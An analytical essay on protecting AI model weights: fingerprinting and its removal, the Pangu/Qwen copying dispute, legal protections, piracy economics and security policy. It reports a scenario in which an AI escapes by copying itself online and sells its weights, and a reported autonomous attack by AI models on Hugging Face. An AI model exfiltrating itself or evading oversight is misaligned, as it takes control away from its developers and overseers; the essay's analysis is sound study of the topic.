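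A tool for detecting copied code found that less than 1.3% of the new program's structure overlapped with earlier versions. By that measure, the new program is an imitation. But Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet, objected that Blanchard knew the old code far too well to claim a clean-room rewrite. The AI agent may also have encountered chardet in its training data. Nobody has taken the case to court, so it is unclear whether the new licence is valid.

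Hatta argues that licences like the LGPL have always depended on rewriting being expensive. A company that wanted to use a program without sharing its own changes could write a replacement, but following the licence was cheaper. For a small library, that may no longer be the case. Chardet was a favourable case for rewriting, because its source code was public and the person directing the rewrite understood it thoroughly.

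A program sold without its source code is harder to imitate, but an AI agent can run it, record what it does and test a replacement against it. Copy protection would not prevent this, since the imitator can buy a legitimate copy. Hatta expects only the largest and most complex systems to remain too expensive to rewrite.

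## Proving that a model is a copy, and what the law adds

A developer that fails to prevent copying can still try to prove it afterwards. A fingerprint is a feature of a model that lets its developer recognise copies of it and models built from those copies. It does not stop a copier from running the weights, so it only helps if the developer can use the proof, for example to sue or embarrass a rival.

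### Natural and planted fingerprints

A natural fingerprint is a pattern that ordinary training leaves in a model. Training starts from random weights, and further training rarely moves them far enough to hide where they began. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models from two random starting points on two collections of text. Models had clearly related weights when they shared a starting point, even if they were trained on different text, but not when they shared only the text.

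Someone who has both models' weight files can compare the weights directly. They can also run the same text through both models and compare the intermediate values, which takes more computation.

A planted fingerprint is a secret that the developer trains into the model, usually a set of prompts with fixed replies. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight prompts that share one reply, all random strings, and treats a single match as proof. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong replies, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of matches. A developer can also plant a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that appears, for instance, when it answers medical questions.

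Secret prompts work on any model the developer can query. Comparing weights requires the suspect's weight file, which a rival running stolen weights on its own servers is unlikely to hand over without a court order.

An unusual skill can also identify a copy. In 2024, the builders of the model Llama3-V released it as their own work. Critics noticed that both Llama3-V and an earlier model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, could read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. The builders eventually withdrew Llama3-V.

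### How often an innocent model matches

Suppose a developer plants ten secret prompts, and an innocent model has a 1-in-100 chance of giving the expected reply to each. If the matches are independent, the chance of five or more is

*P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 10*

where *C*(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the ten prompts. The total is about 0.000000024, or roughly 2 in 100 million. Even if the developer tested all 2.9 million model collections on Hugging Face, it would have only about a 7% chance of accusing anyone falsely.

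But matches may not be independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and often on answers from each other's models. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models with different origins give nearly identical replies to many open-ended prompts. A model that isn't a copy but matches one secret prompt may therefore be much more likely to match the others.

Suppose that one innocent model in 1,000 was trained on text that makes it give each expected reply half the time. Such a model would match five or more prompts 62% of the time. The overall chance of a false match would rise to about 6 in 10,000, some 26,000 times the original figure, although the average match rate for each prompt would still be about 1%. A developer who tested prompts one at a time on a few other models could easily miss this. The developer should test the whole set on many models, and choose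 replies that nobody would produce by accident. Instructional Fingerprinting can accept a single match because it uses replies of this kind. If innocent models gave each expected reply 1% of the time, requiring only one match in eight would wrongly identify about 8% of them as copies.

Natural fingerprints can also mislead. Two companies that happened to use the same software and the same random starting point would produce related weights without either copying the other. This is unlikely, but a company accused of copying could reasonably raise the possibility.

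Identifying a model by its ordinary answers is even less reliable. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by how often they chose various words when asked for a single token. When set so that the two error rates were equal, the method missed 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones, or nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 mismatched pairs in the test. It also placed an Nvidia model, openly built on Meta's Llama, closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because Nvidia had retrained it heavily. The method might help a developer decide which models to investigate, but it could not support an accusation by itself.

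### What survives retraining

A copier will often change the model before using it, usually by fine-tuning it, merging it (blending its weights with another model's), rounding its weights, or pruning it (removing parts of the model).

Comparing weights still works well after these changes. Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins. When they added random noise as large as the weights themselves to a small Qwen model, the noise ruined the model without hiding its origin. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but their measure of similarity stayed above 99% of its maximum.

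*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares samples of the weights, so it does not have to download whole models. It found the correct parent of all 13 derived models in the main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. A heavily compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also estimated the proportions in which models had been combined to make a merged model. Its estimates were within 0.011 of the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 published by the merged model's author.

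The test was small, and a tool that wrongly matched 3% of unrelated pairs would have about a 4% chance of making no errors in 107 attempts. A natural fingerprint of this kind can prove that someone copied a model, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that comparing weights cannot detect an imitation made by distillation, because the student model has its own weights.

Planted fingerprints have a more mixed record, even in tests of fine-tuning, which *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as historically the main test of their durability. In *DNF* (2026), two short rounds of fine-tuning completely erased a scheme called HashChain but left Instructional Fingerprinting working 100% of the time. *KinGuard* (2026) found that a version of Instructional Fingerprinting was unreliable after fine-tuning and that merging quickly erased it. KinGuard's tests used up to 52,000 examples,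 compared with 5,000 in each of DNF's rounds, which probably explains part of the difference. Both papers also propose their own schemes, so there was some incentive to find weaknesses in older ones.

In *FPEdit* (2025), a planted fingerprint worked almost perfectly after rounding and more than 90% of the time on average after pruning removed 5–20% of the model. It weakened as the researchers merged in more of another model that lacked the fingerprint.

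### Deliberate removal

A copier who knows about fingerprints may try to remove or hide them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes that identify a model by its answers. They assumed that the copier knew how each scheme worked but not the developer's secrets. They defeated eight schemes completely and the other two 94% and 65% of the time, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. A developer who finds no fingerprint in a rival's model therefore cannot take that as evidence that the rival did not copy.

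Natural fingerprints may be harder to remove. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested one based on how a model's internal activity changes as it processes text. An attacker who knew the whole method retrained two models to evade it, but this only slightly reduced their similarity to the originals on 200 test inputs that the owner had kept private. The two models had about 7 billion and 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate disguise can defeat three of the four kinds of comparison their own tool makes, and they make no claim about a copier who can afford large-scale retraining.

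### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger model with several specialised sub-networks, then training the larger model further.

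Yoon and colleagues compared the models in four steps:

1. Take four tables of weights from each layer. These tables control how the model relates the words in a text to one another.
2. Calculate each table's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread.
3. Plot these values from the first layer to the last, giving one curve for each kind of table, and rescale the curves so that only their shapes matter.
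4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means that the shapes are identical.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave very similar curves for models openly derived from one another, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

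Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said that Huawei had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. Critics had also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused, according to zhangxinyue's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025). The notice is weak evidence that Huawei copied the model, because a company can reuse another's code without using its weights.

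Some commentators objected that standard deviations could not show copying. The objection has some merit, because the method reduces millions of weights to a single number per table, and models with similar designs might produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, close to Pangu's 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that what appears to be the same method gives near-maximum scores for some models of the same series, so it cannot always distinguish a closely related model from a copy.

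However, Pangu and Qwen were supposed to be unrelated, and the method has done well in later tests. Zhang and Goldstein report 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench. The correlation justifies a closer comparison of the weights, but it does not prove that Huawei copied Qwen's. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

The dispute was never resolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the lack of a resolution to the absence of a neutral party who could repeat the analysis. They add that people argued for days about the score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the usual scores for unrelated models.

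Even a conclusive match might not have helped Alibaba much in court. It had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. Alibaba could have complained about missing credit, but not about the use of its weights.

### Does copyright cover weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private has a better complaint, but copyright may not help it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that US copyright probably does not cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

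Copyright covers compiled programs, as Apple's case against Franklin established, but Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are different because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. They seem right about individual weights. A court might still give some credit for developers' choices about data and training, but those choices influence the weights only indirectly.

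A developer could instead claim that its weights are a protected compilation of its training data. Most developers do not own that data, and they collect and filter it mostly automatically. The claim would also help authors and publishers who are suing AI companies, because they too argue that models contain the works used to train them.

Copyright probably does protect the ordinary code that runs a model. But a thief who takes only the weights can write new code to run them, or use one of the free programs that run many different models.

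After its LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

Weights probably also fall outside the European Union's database right. Since 1996 the EU has given this separate 15-year right to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The United States has no equivalent. The right covers collections of independent items that users can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2004, in a case about lists of horse races, that money spent on creating data does not count towards this investment. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, add that the right has not produced the investment in databases that the EU hoped for.

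### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law suits closed models much better than copyright does, because it does not require an author. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year uses nearly the same definition. Weights on guarded servers and unpublished training methods easily fit this definition. Besides making copying harder, access controls and limits on outgoing data help to show that the developer took reasonable measures.

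A company that receives stolen weights can also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that they were stolen. A fingerprint can show that a rival has the weights, but the developer still has to show that the rival obtained them improperly. If the theft was deliberate, a US court can also award punitive damages of up to twice the compensation. The EU directive provides only for compensation.

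Trade secret protection ends when the secret becomes generally known. If a thief published a leading model's weights, the developer could still sue the thief but would find it very hard to stop everyone who downloaded them later. A developer that publishes its own weights gives up the secret immediately.

Neither law prevents a rival from discovering the same secret independently, or from studying a product it obtained lawfully. A company accused of distillation could argue that it only studied the answers it had paid for. That argument would be weaker if the company had opened its accounts under false identities, because US law lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret.

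### Terms of use

Many AI developers' terms of use forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce many of these terms. Some developers give customers whatever rights exist in the answers but forbid them to compete, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. Federal copyright law can also override state contract law when a contract would create something like a copyright in material that Congress left unprotected. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses.

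As of 2025, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order under such terms. Developers had closed accounts instead, which works only while the user needs the account. Once someone has downloaded the weights or collected the answers, the developer would have to go to court.

A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Unlike IBM, which had signed licences, an AI developer may not know who its customers are, and someone who later finds the model's answers on a public website has not agreed to any contract.

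Henderson and Lemley think many of these terms should be unenforceable, because they restrict competition and discourage honest research. They would prefer laws that ban specific harmful uses. They acknowledge that developers would then have even fewer ways to stop misuse.

EU law limits contracts more explicitly for ordinary software, where a licence cannot prevent a lawful user from observing and testing a program to learn how it works. US courts, by contrast, have sometimes enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering. The EU rule applies to computer programs, and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

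### Laws against breaking digital locks

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) makes it illegal to break a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to sell tools for doing so. Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 relies on this law. A game is clearly a copyrighted work, so breaking its lock can be illegal even before anyone shares a copy. Legal protection for a lock on model weights is less certain. If copyright does not cover the weights, the developer has to argue that the lock also protects the code supplied with them.

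Two appeal court decisions from 2004 show how far US judges were willing to extend this law. Lexmark sold printers that checked for an approved chip on each toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that passed the check, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark claimed that these chips broke the lock on its printer software. The court disagreed, because the check only controlled whether the printer worked, and anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. One judge warned that manufacturers could otherwise use a trivial program to create a monopoly in replacement parts.

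Chamberlain made garage door openers that accepted a different code each time, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with them. The court rejected Chamberlain's DMCA claim because customers had the right to operate the openers they had bought. It held that breaking a digital lock violates the DMCA only if it has some connection to copyright infringement.

A developer that binds its model to a chip has a better case than Lexmark had if the lock keeps customers from reading the code. It would still have trouble under the Chamberlain decision if the customer copied only the weights and copyright did not cover them. But in 2010 the federal appeal court for the western states, including California, refused to require a connection to infringement, so the result could depend on where the developer sues.

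The EU protects locks through two directives. The one for computer programs mainly targets people who distribute or commercially possess tools made solely to remove protection. The one for other works is broader and also covers breaking a lock. In a 2014 case about Nintendo consoles, the Court of Justice ruled that the broader directive protects only proportionate measures aimed at unauthorised acts. That reading is closer to the Chamberlain decision than to the Californian one.

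Breaking into a developer's servers is a crime in both places whether or not copyright covers what the intruder takes.

### Studying a product to imitate it

Connectix wanted to sell a program that let people play Sony's PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To learn how the console worked, its engineers repeatedly copied and studied Sony's BIOS. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. In 2000 a US appeal court ruled that the temporary copying was fair use, because Connectix needed it to reach the parts of the software that copyright does not protect. Sony wanted to control the market for devices that played its games, but the court held that copyright "does not confer such a monopoly", as quoted by Carrier and Slater.

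Franklin had lost because it sold copies of Apple's programs. An EU company in Connectix's position would have had less freedom. EU law lets a lawful user translate a program back into readable code mainly to make other software work with it, and only if the necessary information is not already available. The user may not use what they learn to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression.

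These decisions allow a company to study a product and imitate it, as long as it writes its own code. A company that distils a closed model is further from infringement than Connectix was, because it never copies the weights, even temporarily. Its legal risk comes mostly from breaking the terms it accepted and from any false details it gave when opening accounts.

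## Whether developers would build barriers: the argument

A lawsuit cannot bring back stolen weights, and the law offers little help against a foreign state. A developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on preventing copying in the first place. It has good reason to build a technical barrier if four premises hold:

1. A copy of the model would be worth a lot to someone else.
2. Losing the model would cost the developer more than the barrier does.
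3. The barrier works well enough.
4. The developer can bear the delay and the lost custom that the barrier causes.

The argument needs all four. In 1969, IBM's programs were useful to anyone with a compatible computer, but IBM used signed contracts instead of locks because contracts protected the programs more cheaply. Locks on downloaded songs achieved little because anyone could copy the same songs from a CD.

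### What a stolen model would be worth

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) estimates what a competitor would pay for the weights of a very expensive model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In its example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice. Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet, then offers its weights to a competitor, Beta. The weights would be just as useful to Beta if a human thief were selling them, so the estimate also applies to ordinary theft.

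An AI selling itself is less far-fetched than it may sound. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). However, escaping from a test is much easier than sending out a terabyte of weights unnoticed.

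Xu and Shulman's estimate amounts to

*value to Beta = value of a monopoly × share of profits left after competition × Beta's share of the market*

The weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, by one estimate. The estimate assumes that a monopoly on models like Alice would be worth one to three times the cost of training. If it were worth much more, investors would already have bid up the price of chips and researchers. The estimate also assumes that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the available profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market.

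The lower figure follows from the assumptions, since half of $1 trillion is $500 billion and 10% of that is $50 billion. The upper figure should be $750 billion, since half of $3 trillion is $1.5 trillion and Beta's share of that is 50%. Xu and Shulman seem not to have halved the $3 trillion. With the correction, Beta would pay at most three-quarters of what Alpha spent on training, whereas Xu and Shulman suggest the price might exceed the training cost.

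Even $750 billion may be too high. Ben Pace, a reader, objected that competition between two sellers can often cut profits by much more than half, because they can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this worked in practice and had looked for data but found none. If only a tenth of the profits remained, the range would fall to $10–150 billion.

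AI companies are probably less exposed to this than sellers of ordinary software. Every answer uses expensive chips, so the price cannot stay below the cost of running them. A company with too few chips to serve the whole market also has less reason to start a price war.

The same method gives lower figures for a model that cost $300 million to train. The weights would be worth $15 million to $225 million to a rival if half the profits survived, and $3 million to $45 million if a tenth did. Even $3 million is more than the $1 million budget RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate, and many times the few hundred thousand dollars a year it might cost to run one copy.

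Beta's market share depends on who Beta is. Customers may be loyal to Alpha or distrust a stolen product, and courts may stop Beta from selling it. But Beta might operate in a country where export controls or politics keep Alpha out, or own robots or chip factories that make the model more useful. A Chinese company that stole Claude would have some of these advantages, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

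The calculation also assumes that Beta cannot get a similar model elsewhere. A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the best free one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6, according to Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. A rival that wanted a model for this kind of work would gain little by stealing Opus 5.5. The strongest closed models are still ahead overall, but only by months, so a thief would have to use them quickly to make much money. A state that wants a military advantage may care much less about the price.

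### When copying helps the seller

A copy can be valuable to someone else without costing the seller anything. Economists have studied this mostly for software with a network effect, meaning that it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. For example, the more popular a spreadsheet program is, the more colleagues each user can exchange files with. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, found that a company selling such a program can sometimes earn more, and charge less, by leaving it unprotected, even if many people copy it.

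Suppose 1,000 companies would each pay up to $100 for a spreadsheet program, plus 5 cents for every person who uses it. Another 1,000 people, mostly students, would use it only if it were free. With copy protection, the program has 1,000 users and the seller can charge $150. Without it, all the students copy the program and the seller can charge $200, but some companies copy it too.

| Seller's choice | Users | Price | Paying companies | Revenue |
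|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 1,000 | $150 | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| No lock, 100 companies copy | 2,000 | $200 | 900 | $180,000 |
| No lock, 300 companies copy | 2,000 | $200 | 700 | $140,000 |

The seller gains from the students' copying because the students were never going to pay. *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* explains that removing the lock may be best when the lock mostly drives copiers away instead of turning them into customers. In this example, removing the lock stops being best once more than a quarter of the companies copy the program. Without the network effect, the seller could charge only $100 and would lose money on every company that copied.

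Takeyama (1994), in *The Welfare Implications of Unauthorized Reproduction of Intellectual Property*, compares unauthorised copying to charging different customers different prices. The seller in effect gives the program to people who value it little and charges everyone else the full price. Under some conditions, copying leaves both the seller and the users better off.

Competition complicates the decision, because a company's customers can switch to a rival. Shy and Thisse (1999), in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, modelled two companies with competing programs. Half the potential users need technical support, which only buyers receive, and half do not. Locks cost nothing and work perfectly. The strength of the network effect is μ, which can be anything from zero to just under a half. Each company's profit, in the model's own units, is

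- (1 − 2μ) ÷ [2(1 − μ)] if neither company uses a lock
- (1 − μ) ÷ 2 if both use locks and μ is below 0.4
- (1 − 2μ)(3 − 4μ) ÷ [2(1 − μ)(5 − 8μ)²] if both use locks and μ is above about 0.44

When μ is 0.2, each company earns 0.4 if both programs have locks and 0.375 if neither does. When μ is 0.45, each earns about 0.056 with locks and 0.091 without. The network effect is then so strong that companies with locks cut their prices sharply to win the people who do not need support. Without locks, those people take free copies, and the companies can charge those who need support about two and a half times as much.

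Shy and Thisse thought the strong network effect was more likely for real software, but acknowledged that they lacked evidence. They cited a 1995 study by Givon and others, which found that people using pirated copies generated about 80% of British sales of spreadsheets and word processors. If this surprisingly high figure is even roughly right, it helps to explain why companies such as Ashton-Tate gave up copy protection.

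These models are a poor guide to the theft of a leading AI model because they assume that the copier is a user who would otherwise pay little or nothing. Students cannot run a one-terabyte model at home, and those with the hardware to run one are more likely to work for a rival or a state. A rival would sell the stolen model's answers to the developer's paying customers. The network effect may also be weaker. Programmers benefit from tools and advice that others have written for the same model, but most people who ask a chatbot a question gain nothing from other people's use of it.

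The models are more useful for understanding why a developer might publish its weights deliberately.

### Why some developers publish their weights

Some developers make their money from something other than selling their software or models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to them. Nvidia also publishes models, and it sells the kind of chips people need to run them. IBM gave away programs in the 1960s for much the same reason.

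Others hope that publishing will bring them staff and a good reputation. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that a closed model gives its developer only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts people to the company. This motive is more plausible for a small company than for one that is already well known.

Moonshot does sell access to its models, but its service is cheaper for most customers than running a copy, and its licence sets extra terms for large companies that offer the model to others. Economists call a similar arrangement indirect appropriation, which *Digital Piracy* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2010) covers in its survey of research on copying. Shy and Thisse give the example of academic journals, whose publishers charged libraries more than individual subscribers because library readers would photocopy the articles. Moonshot's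 licence likewise lets it bargain with the few companies that serve many users, while everyone else uses the model freely.

Two Chinese companies made opposite decisions about publishing model weights in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The launch post on its Kimi website is titled "Advancing Open Intelligence", which suggests a public purpose as well as a commercial one. Alibaba released its own leading model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but kept the weights private, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's API and apps.

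Alibaba's announcement did not mention publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised only to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Alibaba did not say why it treated the models differently.

A clear lead over the competition is not a convincing explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro on coding tests. But the model came first in only four of the 16 tests in the announcement, and it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind the free Kimi K3.1.

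Concern about misuse does not explain the difference either, because both companies took precautions. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot had to limit the model before publishing it because it could not add a filter to other people's copies later. The reduction was small, however, compared with the gain over the previous model, which had scored only 33%. According to Stan, Alibaba also removed data meant to improve attack skills, even though it was keeping the weights and could still filter the model's answers.

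The design of Qwen4-Max may better explain why Alibaba did not publish the weights. PyTorchKR says that the previous model, Qwen3.8-Max, was an enlarged version of an existing design, whereas Alibaba redesigned three parts of Qwen4-Max. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba had published the weights, rivals could have studied the new design, and other cloud companies could have offered the model with much of the same saving.

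Alibaba's decision is also a smaller change than it may seem, because it had kept its largest models closed until August, when it released Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in the Max series with public weights. A company also gains less from each additional user as its product becomes better known, so it might publish models while it is trying to attract programmers and stop once it has enough. This is consistent with what Alibaba did, but Moonshot has continued to publish models that are at least as good.

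Both companies presumably spent a great deal on training. A high first-copy cost makes weights worth protecting only if the developer earns its money by being the only one to have them.

### Whether secrets hold

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated mainly whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of all the others. They also argued about whether the first company to build a powerful AI could keep it to itself, since leaks would help rivals keep up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their blog posts from 2008, guest posts by Carl Shulman and another writer, and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

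Much of the 2008 exchange was about whole-brain emulations, computer models of scanned human brains that could work as people do. Nobody has made one, but like an AI model, an emulation would be extremely expensive to create and cheap to duplicate.

Hanson expected a company to start selling emulations as soon as they cost substantially less than skilled workers. Selling them might cause more leaks, but he thought "the vast revenue would likely be irresistible". He also found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He has been right about the revenue, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to leading models even though others can train their own models on the answers. His estimate of the lead also looks accurate, because Chinese companies publish models that are months behind the best American ones.

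Yudkowsky replied that a company could keep its source code private and still earn revenue, as many already did by selling services or products. Shulman described how this could work for emulations, which could write books, compose music or talk to customers by phone while their data stayed in a safe place. This is very close to API access, which is now the usual arrangement for leading closed models.

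Shulman thought phone services of this kind would be extremely safe from software theft. He has been mostly right about theft of the file itself, but he did not discuss distillation.

Shulman also warned that a company that sold the technology itself would lose sole control of it, because intellectual property rights are not secure, and that competitors would then drive down the returns. The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu support his warning, since both began with files that the developers had given to outsiders. Shulman concluded that even a company interested only in profit should spend some time improving its emulations before selling them. AI developers have been less patient, as Hanson expected.

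Shulman also predicted that a government would take over any company about to release emulations. No government has done this to a leading AI developer. But he expected emulations to push wages below what people need to live on, and today's models have not done that.

In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that leaks happen in every industry, so teams do not get very far ahead of each other. Yudkowsky answered that a company could keep its secrets if it was willing to spend a bit more money. Hanson asked why companies didn't, and Yudkowsky pointed to the US National Security Agency: "The NSA actually does, and they succeed."

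Leaks have since weakened this example. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists many of the National Security Agency's documents, and in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools. The agency has presumably kept many other secrets, but it lost these tools despite its budget, so an AI company can lose its model weights too.

Hanson had already given one answer to his own question, that Silicon Valley software companies tolerate leaks as employees come and go because they learn from other companies' leaks in return. AI researchers also change jobs often, and their employers benefit from hiring people who know how rivals work. The low security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither has achieved the level of secrecy Yudkowsky had in mind, but they do not rule out that a company could.

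An audience member suggested that one key idea might be easier to leak than a vast database of interlinked knowledge, but neither speaker pursued the distinction. Model weights are roughly this kind of database. Methods have spread quickly between AI companies, while no theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's servers has been publicly confirmed. Hanson's view of leaks therefore seems right for know-how but, so far, too pessimistic for weights.

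Shulman's most modest claim, made in 2008, is that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. This may be his most relevant claim for a developer, because a few months is a large part of the time in which a leading model earns most of its money, though a dangerous model needs protecting for longer. He also noted that secrecy depends heavily on the staff. The United States, he wrote, had protected its atomic bomb project from Germany better than from the Soviet Union, because many of the scientists supported communism.

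### Delay and lost custom

Even an effective barrier can do a developer more harm than good. Brianna Rosen warns that stronger security could slow model development. Such a delay matters most to companies with a short lead. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a five-week delay uses up about a fifth of that lead. The developer would be sure to lose that time, even if no theft was ever going to happen.

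Lost customers can also cost more than a theft. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year introduces strict identity checks and withholds its model's reasoning, and as a result loses 2% of its business, or $200 million a year. By the earlier calculation, a rival would gain at most $225 million from stealing a model that cost $300 million to train, and the developer would not expect a theft every year. The developer's own loss from a theft might be larger than the rival's gain, but the measures would still have to prevent a lot of copying to justify the lost revenue.

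Some barriers affect customers much more than others. Limiting outgoing data or requiring two employees to approve access to the weights inconveniences a developer's researchers, but customers do not notice. A developer can introduce many of these measures without disconnecting anyone from the internet. Hiding a model's reasoning or tying the model to particular chips affects paying customers directly, and some of them can now download K3.1 Pro instead. A developer interested only in profit should therefore spend first on guarding its servers.

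How much a developer spends on protection will also depend on its rivals. Companies might all prefer a strict rule that applied to everyone, even though none would adopt the same measures alone, because it would fall behind.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $1 billion, for example through cyberattacks that use the stolen model. A new security measure costs $30 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. It saves the developer an average of $10 million a year, so the developer will not pay for it. But it also saves everyone else an average of $50 million a year, so society as a whole would avoid $60 million in annual losses by spending $30 million.

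This gap between private and public losses is the best argument for Anne Neuberger's view, which Mehta reports, that the government should make AI companies do more. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves how much protection is enough and too often consider only their own profits.

Under the proposal, US agencies would create a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and set the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Examiners with access to internal systems could also settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and the people who rated its security from outside.

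However, a developer's losses can also be larger than the harm to society. When a second seller forces prices down, much of what the developer loses goes to its customers. If competition from a copied model cut the developer's profits by $100 million entirely through lower prices, customers would save about $100 million. A company protecting a harmless product may therefore spend more on barriers than is good for society. Society still has some interest in those profits, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training if a rival could immediately sell the same model.

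Openly published models provide this competition without theft. They limit what closed developers can charge, and they let people use and study AI without asking a few companies for permission. Hiscott and Hendrycks discuss two open letters, one on the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

Security rules could weaken this competition. A measure that costs $30 million a year takes 0.3% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 30% at one that earns $100 million. If every developer had to meet the same standard, small companies might have to leave the market, which would give the large ones a greater share of it and more power.

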